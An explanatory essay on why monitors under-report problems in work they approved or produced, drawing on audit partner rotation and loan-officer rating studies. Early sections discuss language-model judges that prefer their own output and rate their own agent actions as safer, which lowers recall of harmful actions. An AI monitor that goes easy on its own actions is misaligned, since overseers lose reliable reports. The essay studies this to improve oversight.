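# Prior endorsement and self-preference as causes of under-reporting by monitors

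## How involvement can make a monitor report less

A monitor is a person or system whose task is to examine work or actions and report problems. Examples include auditors, code reviewers, drug regulators and the language models that software companies use to check other software. Monitors often report fewer problems with something if they made it themselves or approved an earlier step of it. Researchers have looked for this effect in auditors who would have to reopen accounts they signed and, more recently, in language models. Some language models score their own text above other text of equal quality (self-preference) or rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own (self-attribution bias).

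Under-reporting means flagging fewer real problems than the same monitor would flag without prior involvement. A monitor who flags less only because they have stopped raising false alarms has improved and is not under-reporting.

### Flags, misses and thresholds

A flag is a monitor's report that an item is wrong, risky or in need of review. A monitor's recall is the share of bad items it flags, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, such as a risk rating from 0 to 10, and every item at or above a chosen threshold counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad items but raises more false alarms.

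Researchers often use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random bad item as worse than a random good one. Suppose a monitor gives three harmful actions risk scores of 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones 5, 2 and 1. The harmful action scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless action (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

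If every score drops by one point, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but a monitor with a threshold of 6 flags one harmful action instead of two. Google warns in its developer documentation that AUROC ignores where the threshold sits, which limits its use when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If only the harmful actions lose a point, one pair becomes a tie, which counts as half, and the AUROC drops to 0.83. AUROC therefore falls when a monitor gets worse at telling bad actions from good ones, but not when it becomes equally lenient toward all of them.

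A monitor can accept wrong work or reject correct work for reasons other than involvement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested review across models by having ten language models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code, and none separated the two well. A low number of flags is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is protecting anything.

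### Language models as monitors

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue the text it receives. In a chat, the user's turns contain what a person or another program supplies, and the assistant's turns contain what the model wrote. For each new turn, the model receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier turns. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can edit a file or send an email. A language-model judge scores or compares pieces of work. The same model often acts as both agent and judge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents write a change to a program and then review it. A developer can ask for that review in the same conversation, or paste the change into a fresh context, meaning a new conversation where it appears as outside material.

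### Endorsement and authorship

Prior endorsement means having approved, signed, rated or chosen something before having to check it or its results. For example, a reviewer might approve the design of a payment system and later check the finished system for faults. She built none of it, but a fault that stems from the design is evidence against her decision to approve it. Authorship means having produced the item under review, as when a programmer checks his own code for bugs.

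Accountancy uses one term, "self-review threat", for both prior endorsement and self-preference. In *The Conceptual Framework* (2025), the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants defines it as the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate "a previous judgment made, or an activity performed" by the accountant or a colleague at the same firm. One of the board's examples is an accountant who did the feasibility study for a takeover and then has to decide how to record it in the accounts.

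Treating endorsement and authorship as one category makes sense in an ethics code, because the safeguards overlap, but it is less helpful for finding causes. Someone who endorsed the work has a decision to defend but may not share the author's blind spots, while an author may have those blind spots without having endorsed the work. The two often occur together, and many studies cannot separate their effects. For example, a programmer who submits code for release has, in effect, also approved it.

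### Possible causes

A monitor may under-report to protect her reputation. If a reviewer approves a design and later reports a fault in it, others may ask why she approved it. For accountants, this falls under what IESBA calls a self-interest threat, where a financial or other interest influences judgment. If reputation is the cause, monitors should under-report less when nobody can trace the earlier approval to them.

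Commitment can affect a reviewer's judgment even in private. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people hold to an earlier decision, or invest more in it, despite evidence against it, because they are responsible for it. A committed reviewer may sincerely read an ambiguous test result as a pass. Khullar and colleagues apply this idea to language models and suggest that having generated an action "acts as a commitment that biases subsequent judgment". This describes a pattern in the ratings, but they leave the mechanism to future work, and the pattern could arise without a model having a stake in the outcome.

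Familiarity with one's own style is a different matter, since it requires no earlier decision at all. Prose or code that resembles what one would have written is easy to follow, and ease may pass for quality. For language models researchers can put a number on this, called perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a given model; a model's own output tends to score low. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, treat low perplexity as one contested explanation of self-preference, alongside the model's ability to recognise its own text. (Auditors use "familiarity" in another sense: too long or too close a relationship with a client. Rotation, a rule that replaces the responsible person after a set time, addresses that one.)

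A monitor may also repeat the original mistake when checking the work. A programmer who misreads the requirements writes code that fits the misreading, then approves it because he still misunderstands the requirements, not out of vanity. A language model that reviews its own work in the same conversation is poorly placed to catch such mistakes because, as Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the reviewer and author share their training data, their parameters (the numbers learned in training) and the conversation itself.

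Adding another model is of limited help because models often make the same errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was equivalent to about two independent votes after accounting for shared errors. Similar monitors can therefore miss the same problem even when none of them took part in the work.

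Involved monitors can also report less without being biased, if the work really is better. A good programmer finds few bugs in her own code because she left few. Approved work has already passed a review, so it should contain fewer faults than work nobody has checked. Involved monitors may also know things a stranger doesn't, such as why an odd-looking line is there, and so raise fewer false alarms.

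Two recent papers on language-model judges build this objection into their measurements. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" as a stand-in for true quality, and measures bias as the gap between the score a judge gives its own answer and the gold score for that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses hard questions, where a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad will sometimes favour its own wrong answer by accident. It defines self-preference bias as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. A judge that simply cannot assess the answers should make both errors about as often, so subtracting one probability from the other removes the accidental errors.

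### Failing to notice and failing to report

A missing flag can mean that the monitor never saw the problem, or that it saw the problem and kept quiet. Auditing researchers have long built this distinction into their definition of quality. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote DeAngelo's much-cited version of 1981, the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. In symbols,

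recall = P(notice) × P(report, given notice).

A monitor who notices 70% of problems and reports them all has the same recall as one who notices every problem and reports 70%, but the two need largely different remedies. More time or a second reader may help a monitor who overlooks problems, but would not help one who notices them and stays silent. Reputation mainly affects whether a monitor reports problems, while familiarity and repeated mistakes mainly affect whether the monitor notices them. Commitment could plausibly affect either.

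There is decent evidence that people notice less in their own case. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with samples representative of the UK population (814 and 1,623 people). Participants were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own. This result does not settle the cause, and the second experiment tested motivated reasoning against two other explanations, selective effort and limited insight into how others reason.

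### The test that isolates the effect

The cleanest comparison has the same evaluator judge the same item and varies only the evaluator's involvement. A difference in the judgments then cannot be due to the quality of the work or to how strict the evaluator generally is.

Getting people to judge their own argument as if it were someone else's requires deception. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 online participants to choose an answer to each of five logic problems and write an argument for it. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument said to come from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and argument as the other person's, and showed an answer the participant had never given as the participant's own.

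About half the participants (53%) said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones, so they had become more critical and were also telling good arguments from bad. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the corresponding figures were 69% and 43%. Earlier in that experiment, participants had justified a quick first answer and could revise it. At that stage, the people who later missed the switch changed 20% of their invalid answers to the same problem and 24% of their valid ones, so they were no more likely to change an invalid answer than a valid one.

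The switch changed two things at once. Participants believed that the argument was a stranger's and that they had given a different answer themselves, so they thought they disagreed with the view they were judging. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard disagreement as part of what makes people careful. People who had answered correctly were also more likely to spot the switch (64% against 41% in the first experiment) and so be excluded, which left a group that leans towards weaker solvers. Reputation seems an unlikely explanation, because the participants were paid strangers on the internet.

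Language models make the comparison much easier, because an experimenter can present the same text in two separate conversations and the model carries nothing over between them. Khullar and colleagues moved an action from the user's turn to the assistant's earlier turn, while Chae and colleagues changed only a label identifying whose work it was. These two ways of implying involvement may not have the same effect.

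The difference between a model's scores in the original conversation and in a fresh context includes the effect of mistaken reasoning in the conversation, since the fresh context removes that reasoning. It leaves out mistakes that come from training. If training has led a model to misunderstand a security rule, the model will misunderstand it in both contexts, and the mistake cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The measured difference can therefore be smaller than what an organisation loses by having no truly independent check.

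Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of involvement at work, because they can't observe the same auditor both having signed last year's accounts and not having signed them. Field studies have to compare different people, or the same file before and after it changes hands, so any difference in reporting could have an innocent explanation.

### What a fall in recall costs

In an invented example, a monitor checks all of an AI agent's actions, 50 of which are harmful. With a recall of 90%, it flags 45 of the harmful actions and misses 5. If involvement lowers its recall to 70%, it flags 35 and misses 15. The drop of 20 percentage points in recall triples the number of harmful actions that get through.

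The change would be easy to overlook. Suppose that in both cases the monitor also flags 10% of the 950 harmless actions, which makes 95 false alarms. The total number of flags then falls from 140 to 130, and someone who watches only that total would think there was less to flag that week. A developer who tested the monitor on other systems' actions would still expect it to catch 90% of harmful actions. Khullar and colleagues warn that thresholds chosen this way may miss their target once a model is rating its own actions. Lowering the threshold could bring back the ten missing flags. But the number of false alarms in this example stayed the same, so scores fell only for harmful actions, and a lower threshold would probably flag more harmless ones too.

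## Auditors who must reopen accounts they signed

Public companies publish accounts every year, and an outside auditor examines them so that investors don't have to take the company's word. The auditor then signs off with a written opinion that the accounts are fair under the accounting rules and free of material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to someone deciding whether to invest. One partner of the audit firm, the lead partner, takes responsibility for the opinion and usually audits the same company again the following year.

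Each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing figures, so an audit partner repeatedly has to revisit her own earlier decisions. Suppose she accepted last year that a customer would pay the £5 million it owed the company, and this year the customer is bankrupt. If the customer failed after she signed, the company records a loss this year and last year's accounts stand. If the customer was already insolvent and the company should have known, last year's profit was too high and her audit opinion was wrong. If the error is material, the company has to issue a restatement, which is a corrected version of the published accounts.

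The £5 million is lost either way. Because it is often hard to say exactly when a customer became unable to pay, a partner who would rather not reopen last year's accounts can treat an old error as a new event, perhaps sincerely. A restatement gives shareholders and their lawyers a reason to ask whether the audit was poor, though it doesn't prove that it was, since managers can deceive a careful auditor.

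### Staw's experiment and its replications

Researchers often explain this kind of reluctance as escalation of commitment, an idea that comes from Staw's (1976) investment study, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Staw had 240 business students role-play an investment decision, varying whether they were personally responsible for an earlier investment and whether it had gone well or badly. Students put the most money into the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had gone badly. The usual explanation is self-justification, according to which people keep investing because they want to prove to themselves and others that they are competent, and they hope the earlier decision will still pay off (Whyte, 1993).

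The finding has had a mixed record since then. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, retested it using the standard methods of experimental economics. They varied responsibility, whether news about the investment was good or bad, and whether it came with a loss or a gain. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the initial investment. Men and women also behaved differently. This supports a role for responsibility, though a more qualified one than Staw's result suggests.

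Other attempts to replicate Staw's study have gone less well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered (its plan was fixed in advance) and also repeated two other experiments, found partial support for Staw's result. Responsibility probably does matter under some conditions, but Staw's result is too uncertain to support an argument about auditors by itself.

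The result also concerns spending, and an auditor has no money to put into the company. McNamara (2002) distinguishes investing more in a failing project, persisting with it too long, and refusing to acknowledge that it has deteriorated. The refusal is what matters for an auditor, and McNamara notes that researchers have studied it least.

### Experiments with auditors

A bank's accounts include an allowance for credit losses, which estimates how much of its lending will not be repaid. The auditor has to judge whether the allowance is large enough. A favourable view of the loans keeps the allowance small and makes the bank look healthier. An auditor who took that view last year has an earlier judgement to defend when a borrower starts to struggle.

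In *The Relation of Judgment, Personal Involvement, and Experience in the Audit*, Jeffrey (1992) had 41 auditors evaluate bank loans. One group had high personal involvement in a series of audits and the other had low involvement. Jeffrey expected experience to protect auditors, because those who have seen many loans and learned which ones failed have better evidence than their own earlier opinion. She predicted that inexperienced auditors would judge the loans more favourably than experienced ones when involvement was high, and that experience would make no difference when involvement was low. The results were consistent with her predictions, as inexperienced auditors escalated their commitment and experience reduced the effect.

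The 41 participants were spread over four combinations of involvement and experience, with only about ten people in each. Jeffrey could assign involvement but not experience, and auditors who stay in the profession for years may differ from beginners in other ways. If the result holds, it is reassuring about audit partners, who are senior. But partners also have to consider client relationships and possible lawsuits, and experience in judging loans does not remove those concerns.

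Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments on escalation and found that people responsible for a failing decision were no more likely to seek out facts that supported it than people who were not responsible. One experiment was a larger repeat of a widely cited study that had reported a biased search for information. Responsibility could still bias what people remember, how they interpret the facts they have, and what they are willing to say about them. The experiments do not rule out a small effect on search, and in a real audit the partner also decides which facts her staff collect.

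The experiment in *Escalating Commitment and Restatements*, presented at a 2019 accounting conference, comes closest to the real problem. An audit partner learns of a possible error in accounts that already carry an audit opinion. In one version the partner had signed with the firm's name, in another the opinion carried the firm's name and the partner's name appeared separately, and in a third the partner had signed personally. The researchers also varied whether the opinion was the participant's own or another partner's.

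This design could separate the effects of commitment and fear of a lawsuit, which normally occur together. Commitment should make partners less willing to correct their own opinions, perhaps most of all when they signed by name, but should not affect their willingness to correct someone else's. Fear of a lawsuit could make a named partner more willing to correct the accounts. The conference abstract describes the design but reports no result.

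Some evidence suggests that auditors do not always defend the original accounts. According to Notre Dame Business' *To Restate or Not Restate*, the accounting professor David Ricchiute found that confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, does not always prevail when a company may have to restate its accounts. The kind of information an audit team has may also influence what it recommends.

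### The rules on rotation

The profession's ethics code, issued by IESBA, calls this danger the self-review threat. It arises to some degree in any repeat audit. Regulators accept repeat audits because an auditor who knows a company can work faster and spot things a newcomer would miss, but they limit how long one partner can stay on a company's audit.

Partner rotation in the United States was a compromise. Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, traces it to a 1977 study by Senator Lee Metcalf, who worried that auditors grew too close to the companies they audited and raised the option of making companies change audit firms periodically. A commission set up by the accountants' professional body replied that changing the people within the firm could bring the same advantages. The profession adopted partner rotation in 1978.

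For many years lead partners had to leave a client after seven years and could return after two. Congress tightened the rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, now requires a lead partner to leave after five consecutive years and stay away for five more. The same limits apply to the review partner, a second partner who checks the quality of the audit.

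Accountants call the time a partner must spend away from a client's audit a cooling-off period. Without it, a lead partner could step down after five years and become the reviewer of accounts that rest on her own decisions. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) reports that many large audit firms supported rotation but asked the SEC for shorter cooling-off periods, especially for reviewers. One critic objected that partners could spend a short cooling-off period as the client's "relationship partner" and then take over the audit again.

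Rotating audit partners is meant to keep them from growing too close to the client's managers and to provide what accountants call a fresh look, from someone with no earlier approvals to defend. Closeness to the managers grows over years, but a partner has an opinion of her own to defend as soon as she has signed once. If commitment to past opinions is the problem, partners should be most willing to reopen old accounts in their first year, and that willingness should drop early.

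### Errors made and errors found

American audit reports did not name the lead partner until 2017, which made partner rotation hard to study. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, identified partners from letters between companies and the SEC, which sometimes list the partner as a recipient of a copy. They compared companies that had changed partner with those that had not. The change had no detectable effect on how often accounts contained misstatements, but companies discovered and announced past misstatements more often after a new partner arrived.

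An invented example shows why this combination suggests earlier under-reporting. There are two groups of 1,000 companies. In one group, each company keeps its lead audit partner, and in the other, each company gets a new one. Each group starts the year with 200 companies whose old accounts contain an unreported error. During the year, the auditors in each group sign 100 new sets of accounts that are wrong.

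| | Partner stays | New partner |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New accounts signed with an error | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Old errors waiting to be found | 200 | 200 |
| Old errors found and announced | 20 (10% of them) | 30 (15% of them) |

Both groups started with 200 errors to find, but the new partners announced ten more than the partners who had signed the accounts, who left ten comparable errors alone. The new partners weren't better auditors in general, since they missed no fewer new errors. They differed only in what they did about old accounts. If nothing else differed between the groups, having signed the accounts lowered recall from 15% to 10%.

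The example assumes that researchers can count every error, but they count only those that somebody eventually reports. Suppose auditors let 100 errors through and half later come to light, so researchers count 50. If new partners let 125 through, but only 40% come to light because the partners are now reluctant to reopen accounts they have signed, researchers again count 50. Reluctance to report could therefore keep the measured misstatement rate unchanged after rotation even though errors had risen.

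Gipper and colleagues could test the pattern on a much larger sample because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, gave them confidential records naming the partners. The records covered 3,333 clients of the six largest US audit firms between 2008 and 2014 and included 3,852 changes of lead partner within the same audit firm. Gipper and colleagues mostly followed the same company over the five years of a partner's term, whereas Laurion and colleagues compared companies with and without a change of partner.

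The two studies agree on restatements. Companies announced a restatement in about 6% of the years in the sample. Gipper and colleagues estimate that this rate fell by half a percentage point with each year the partner stayed, or about two points between the first year and the fifth, which is a third of the average rate. The share of accounts that later needed restating barely changed with the partner's tenure. The extra announcements came in the first two years after rotation, a little later than the simplest version of the commitment theory predicts. But a second-year partner has signed only one set of accounts, so her predecessor signed most of the accounts she could reopen.

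Even so, they conclude that the benefits of a fresh look have little support, and the published version of their paper, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, keeps that conclusion. The other five of their six measures of audit quality showed no reliable trend over the partner's term. They think their sample was large enough to reveal even a small trend. For example, they could have detected a yearly change in accruals (the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash) worth 0.07% of a company's total assets.

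Most of those five measures concern the accounts the partner is auditing now. Inspectors ask whether this year's audit had enough evidence behind it, and accruals give a rough idea of how much managers may have manipulated this year's profit. Restatement announcements concern old accounts, and Gipper and colleagues call them particularly suited to detecting a fresh look. All six measures are relevant to whether rotation improves the average audit, but the announcements are the most relevant to whether auditors avoid reopening their own work, and they point towards under-reporting.

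One of the other measures comes close to a monitor's recall. Auditors of larger US companies also give an opinion on the company's internal controls, the procedures that should prevent errors in the accounts. Gipper and colleagues looked at accounts that companies later had to restate and found that the auditor had warned of weak controls at the time in about 10% of cases. This figure resembles recall because all these accounts were faulty. It did not change reliably with the partner's tenure, so partners do not seem to become less willing to flag weak controls in current accounts the longer they stay. Recall was already low at the start of a partner's tenure, so something other than long involvement must account for most of the problem.

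### Other explanations for the extra discoveries

A new partner might find more old errors simply because her team works more hours. Gipper and colleagues found that total audit hours jump in the first two years after a change of partner and then decline. The lead partner's own hours are also high in her first year, and by the fifth they are about 15% below their level in the third. Announcements are also high in the first two years after the change, but the comparison of announcements does not hold hours constant. We therefore cannot tell from it whether a long-serving partner who put in the same extra time would have found the same errors.

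If newcomers find more errors because they spend more hours on the accounts, an audit firm could pay for more hours without replacing anyone. But the effect of the extra hours is hard to separate, in principle, from the effect of having no prior opinion. A newcomer spends extra time partly because she has to ask why a figure is what it is, whereas the partner who approved it thinks he already knows. If she finds an error by asking, both the hours and her lack of a prior opinion have contributed.

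New teams raise the same difficulty. Gipper and colleagues studied cases where a new lead partner arrived with a new review partner or senior manager. During the team's first term, companies were more likely to announce restatements and auditors were more likely to warn of weak controls. Once the analysis controlled for new teams, the lead partner's own tenure no longer predicted announcements. This could mean a new partner changes little if she relies on people who helped to prepare last year's audit. But new senior managers also add audit hours, which could explain the result instead.

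Lost knowledge of the client cannot explain the rise in discoveries, since an auditor who knows a company less well should find fewer of its old errors. Such an auditor should also miss more new errors, and there are signs of this, as the accounts that new teams signed were more likely to need restating later. Any measure that combines old errors found with new errors missed may therefore understate the benefit of a fresh look.

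New partners may also be more cautious in general. Laurion and colleagues found that deferred tax valuation allowances rose after rotation. A company with past losses can often count future tax savings as an asset if it expects enough profit to use them, and the allowance writes down the part it may never use. The rise could equally mean either that the previous partner was too optimistic about the company's prospects or that the new partner is too pessimistic. Being too pessimistic carries little risk for the new partner, because people will blame the bad news on her predecessor. Extra caution alone is a weaker explanation for restatements, since a restatement normally corrects an identified error, while an allowance is an estimate about the future.

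The timing of a correction can also mislead. Audit firms sometimes replace a partner because something has gone wrong, and the new partner then oversees a correction that was already on its way. Gipper and colleagues found that 38% of partner changes came before the five-year limit. They separated these early departures into those that could be explained by retirement, promotion, a move or temporary leave, and those that could not. In the year before an unexplained early departure, companies were more likely to restate that year's accounts and to announce a restatement. The study found no such pattern before explainable departures. Changes at the five-year limit are better evidence because their date is fixed in advance, but the letters that Laurion and colleagues used do not come from a random set of companies.

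### Studies that found no benefit

Kuang and colleagues collected cases of compulsory audit partner rotation by hand from company filings with the SEC. In *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, they report no evidence that rotation materially improves audits, whichever comparison group or measure of quality they used. Their only statistically significant result suggests that accounts are more likely to contain a material misstatement after a rotation, particularly when the audit firm had not been with the client for long. They call this evidence somewhat limited.

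This is roughly what we would expect if client knowledge matters, because a new partner can draw more on colleagues and old files when the audit firm has worked for the company for many years. The result concerns errors that auditors let through after rotation, so it is compatible with new partners being more willing to correct old errors. It is harder to reconcile with the unchanged misstatement rate that Laurion and colleagues found, though the two studies used different samples.

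As Gipper and colleagues summarise it, a study by Litt and colleagues (2014) also found lower reporting quality after rotation, judging by accruals and by auditors' warnings that a company might not survive. The study followed companies that had recently changed audit firm and assumed that the lead partner then changed after exactly five years. PCAOB records show that early rotations are common, so the study must have put some partner changes in the wrong year, although Litt and colleagues had heard of only one early rotation when they surveyed 13 offices of the four largest audit firms. The study's measures also concern current accounts rather than the correction of old ones.

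Gipper and colleagues show in their review that studies from other countries and other kinds of organisation also point in both directions. They suggest that some of the disagreement comes from comparing different companies with each other, whereas they could compare each company with itself at different points in a partner's term. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, make the same criticism of studies of how long companies keep an audit firm. Most researchers have compared one relationship with another, although the question is how quality changes within a relationship. A company that keeps its auditor for decades is probably different from one that often changes auditors.

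### The year before rotation

Outgoing partners know that a successor will soon read their files, which should in theory make them more careful. The auditors in Winn's experiment agreed, and expected partners to put slightly more effort into the last year before rotation than into other years.

Winn asked experienced US auditors to divide their time among several clients, divide the time for one client among tasks, and say how large a correction they would propose for an error they had found. Some auditors read that they would continue with the client, and others that they would have to leave after this audit. Winn also varied the chance that the PCAOB would inspect the work. Auditors who were about to leave planned less time for the client and moved that time to a future client. Within the audit, they planned more time for documentation and less for reviewing the financial statements. A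 high risk of inspection offset the fall in effort.

The corrections they proposed did not differ in size. In DeAngelo's terms, the outgoing auditors put less work into discovering errors but were about as willing to report the one they had. Part of the rotation effect may therefore have an innocent explanation. If partners look less carefully in their last year, their successors will find errors that the partners missed rather than hid. However, the participants were correcting an error in a hypothetical company's current accounts, so they did not have to contradict an opinion they had signed.

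Evidence from China suggests that auditors there respond differently as rotation approaches. Winn describes work by Lennox and colleagues, who had access to usually private records of the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in the outgoing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. The final-year rise looks like partners fixing problems before someone else reads the files. Partners in China sign audit reports by name, which American partners did not do at the time, so the Chinese partners may have had more of their own reputation at stake.

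### What a partner risks by reporting

American partners have something to lose from reporting, even without their names on the audit report. The unexplained early departures that Gipper and colleagues identified were also more common after the PCAOB found fault with an audit, especially when the fault was serious. The researchers conclude that poor audits have consequences for partners' careers. A partner considering reopening last year's accounts might reasonably expect some career consequences as well.

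The same pattern could arise because clients push out auditors who object too much. Gipper and colleagues cite Carl Bass, whom Arthur Andersen took off the Enron audit, and Ronald Safran, whom KPMG removed from the Xerox audit, as partners who may have lost a client for challenging its accounting. Under either explanation, silence is safer for the partner, but the remedies differ. Protection from the client would help a partner who is trying to report an error, but would do little for one who wants to avoid admitting her own mistake.

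A new partner still has an interest in the old opinion, because the same firm signed it. IESBA's definition of the self-review threat includes colleagues' judgments for this reason. If loyalty to the firm keeps old errors hidden, changing the audit firm should reveal more of them than changing the partner. Gipper and colleagues found 431 changes of audit firm. The new firms were more likely to warn of weak controls in accounts that later proved wrong, but companies did not announce significantly more restatements. The PCAOB was also more likely to find fault with the new firms' audits, which suggests that the firms were still learning. This is weak evidence either way, since there were so few cases and companies often change auditor because of some trouble.

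### The price of a fresh look

Rotation separates the person who made a decision from the person who deals with its results, an idea that has some support outside auditing. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested it in a working organisation (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*) and found conditional support for using it to reduce escalation. Banks also rotate staff for similar reasons.

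For audit firms, the costs are easier to measure than the benefits. Gipper and colleagues found that a new partner's first year takes more hours, and that audit fees, adjusted for hours worked, are about 1.4% lower than in her third year. Fees recover over the following years. The first-year discount appears mainly in cities where audit firms compete hard for clients, which is consistent with companies using the change of partner to bargain.

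The firms try to soften the change, which may lose some of its benefit. At larger clients, total partner hours rise in the outgoing partner's fifth year while her own hours fall. Gipper and colleagues take this as a sign that the next partner is already learning the client by shadowing her. This helps preserve knowledge of the company, but the new partner may also have heard, and perhaps accepted, the reasons for many of the old decisions before it becomes her job to question them.

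## Loan officers who rate the borrowers they manage

Researchers who study auditors can count only the errors that somebody eventually reports. Bank lending allows a more direct test, because a borrower who cannot pay will default whether or not anyone gave a warning. Researchers can therefore check what a bank's staff said about its borrowers against later defaults.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, made this comparison at a large multinational bank in Argentina. They analysed ratings from December 1997 to December 2001, using the bank's internal records on 1,248 small and medium-sized firms and 100 loan officers. The figures given for this bank come from the April 2008 working paper. The abstract of the 2010 *Journal of Finance* version has the same main findings but no figures, so the final estimates may differ.

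### One officer with two jobs

Each firm had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend it and reported a monthly rating of its repayment risk, from 1 (lowest) to 5. Officers chose freely among 1, 2 and 3, but had to give a 4 or 5 to a firm in default or foreclosure. By downgrading a firm from 1 to 2 or 3, an officer could therefore warn of trouble before the firm failed. Over the whole sample, 10% of firms rated 1 defaulted within twelve months, compared with 37% of those rated 2 and 49% of those rated 3.

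When an officer downgraded a firm she had managed for two years, she also cast doubt on her own judgment, because she had recommended the firm's loans. Her pay gave her little reason to report bad news anyway. She received a fixed wage and a discretionary bonus that tended to grow with the revenue from her firms, and nothing in her contract rewarded accurate ratings.

The bank's policy recommended that an officer manage a firm for no more than three years. For the first two and a half years, the chance that she would hand over the firm was below 5% a month. It rose above 15% a month just before the third anniversary and then fell by half. Of the officers still managing a firm in month 34, 58% handed it over within the next three months.

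The handover date depended on when the officer had taken over the firm, so she could predict it and the firm's health did not affect it. As with audit partners, other handovers are weaker evidence, because the bank often moved firms in default to a specialist.

A firm's real risk also changes over three years, and Hertzberg and colleagues needed to separate those changes from changes in the officer's honesty. They used a public registry in which Argentina's central bank published every bank's ratings of its borrowers. The median firm borrowed from seven banks. If a firm's prospects visibly worsened, officers at the other banks should have downgraded it too, so the researchers looked at how much information the officer's rating added to the other banks' ratings.

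They also had a computer-generated rating for each firm, based on its financial statements, repayment history and collateral. The officer had no discretion over this rating, but officers can sometimes influence even ratings of this kind. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, which covers almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications, reports that officers with volume-based pay manipulated ratings even when a bank computed them from hard information alone. In Argentina, however, the predictive power of the computer rating showed no pattern as rotation approached, so if officers were manipulating its inputs, the manipulation did not follow the same pattern as their own ratings.

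### Ratings that lost their meaning and regained it

Suppose other banks rate two firms alike, but the officer gives one a 1 and the other a 2. If her ratings add information to theirs, the firm with the 2 should default more often. At the end of the officer's first year with a firm, the gap in default rates was about 20 percentage points. By the end of the second year it was zero, so her choice between a 1 and a 2 added nothing to the other banks' ratings. The gap reopened during the third year and reached 28 points as rotation became likely.

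Over the first two years, the ratings also became more optimistic than those of other banks. This reversed in the third year, when the average rating worsened by 12% of a standard deviation, or about an eighth of a step on the five-point scale. The shift is small because most firms had a rating of 1 throughout. It is also less consistent than the change in the default gap, since the average rating moved back towards optimism in the quarter when most rotations happened.

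Together, the two results suggest that officers gave good ratings to firms that were likely to default, rather than being equally lenient towards every firm. The ratings were far from perfect even at their best, when their simple correlation with default over the next year was 0.17.

An officer's reluctance to downgrade weak firms may also have reduced lending to the sound firms that officer managed. When ratings became more informative, the bank's lending responded to them more strongly, and its lending to the average firm rose by about 40% relative to other banks' lending between five and two quarters before rotation. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank is willing to lend more overall when it can tell good borrowers from bad ones.

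### Why this looks like silence and not blindness

The same officers who gave uninformative ratings at the end of year two gave informative ones less than a year later, just before someone else was due to take over. If they had been unable to recognise a weak borrower, it would be odd for them to acquire the skill at that point. Gradually getting to know a firm does not explain the change either, because the ratings should then have become more accurate each year, but they got worse before they got better.

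The ratings of officers who ended up keeping their firms also improved before the likely rotation date, following the same pattern as those of officers who left. The prospect of a successor can explain this, but the arrival of one can't, because the officers who stayed were never replaced. Their ratings stopped improving once the date had passed.

Hertzberg and colleagues tested several other explanations. One was that officers rated firms badly when they were busy, but the pattern remained after they controlled for each officer's circumstances in each month. Another was that long relationships were unusual because officers kept firms with no bad news. To test this, the researchers took relationships that had lasted at least 21 months and pretended that rotation was due at the end of year two. Ratings improved before the real rotation date but not before the pretend one.

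It is harder to rule out that officers looked more carefully as the handover approached. The computer rating performed steadily, which suggests that officers kept collecting documents from the firms throughout, and this required regular contact. The researchers infer from this that officers probably knew about as much in year two as in year three. But the officer's own rating also drew on her view of the managers' competence and honesty, and she could have put off thinking hard about those until a successor was likely to do so.

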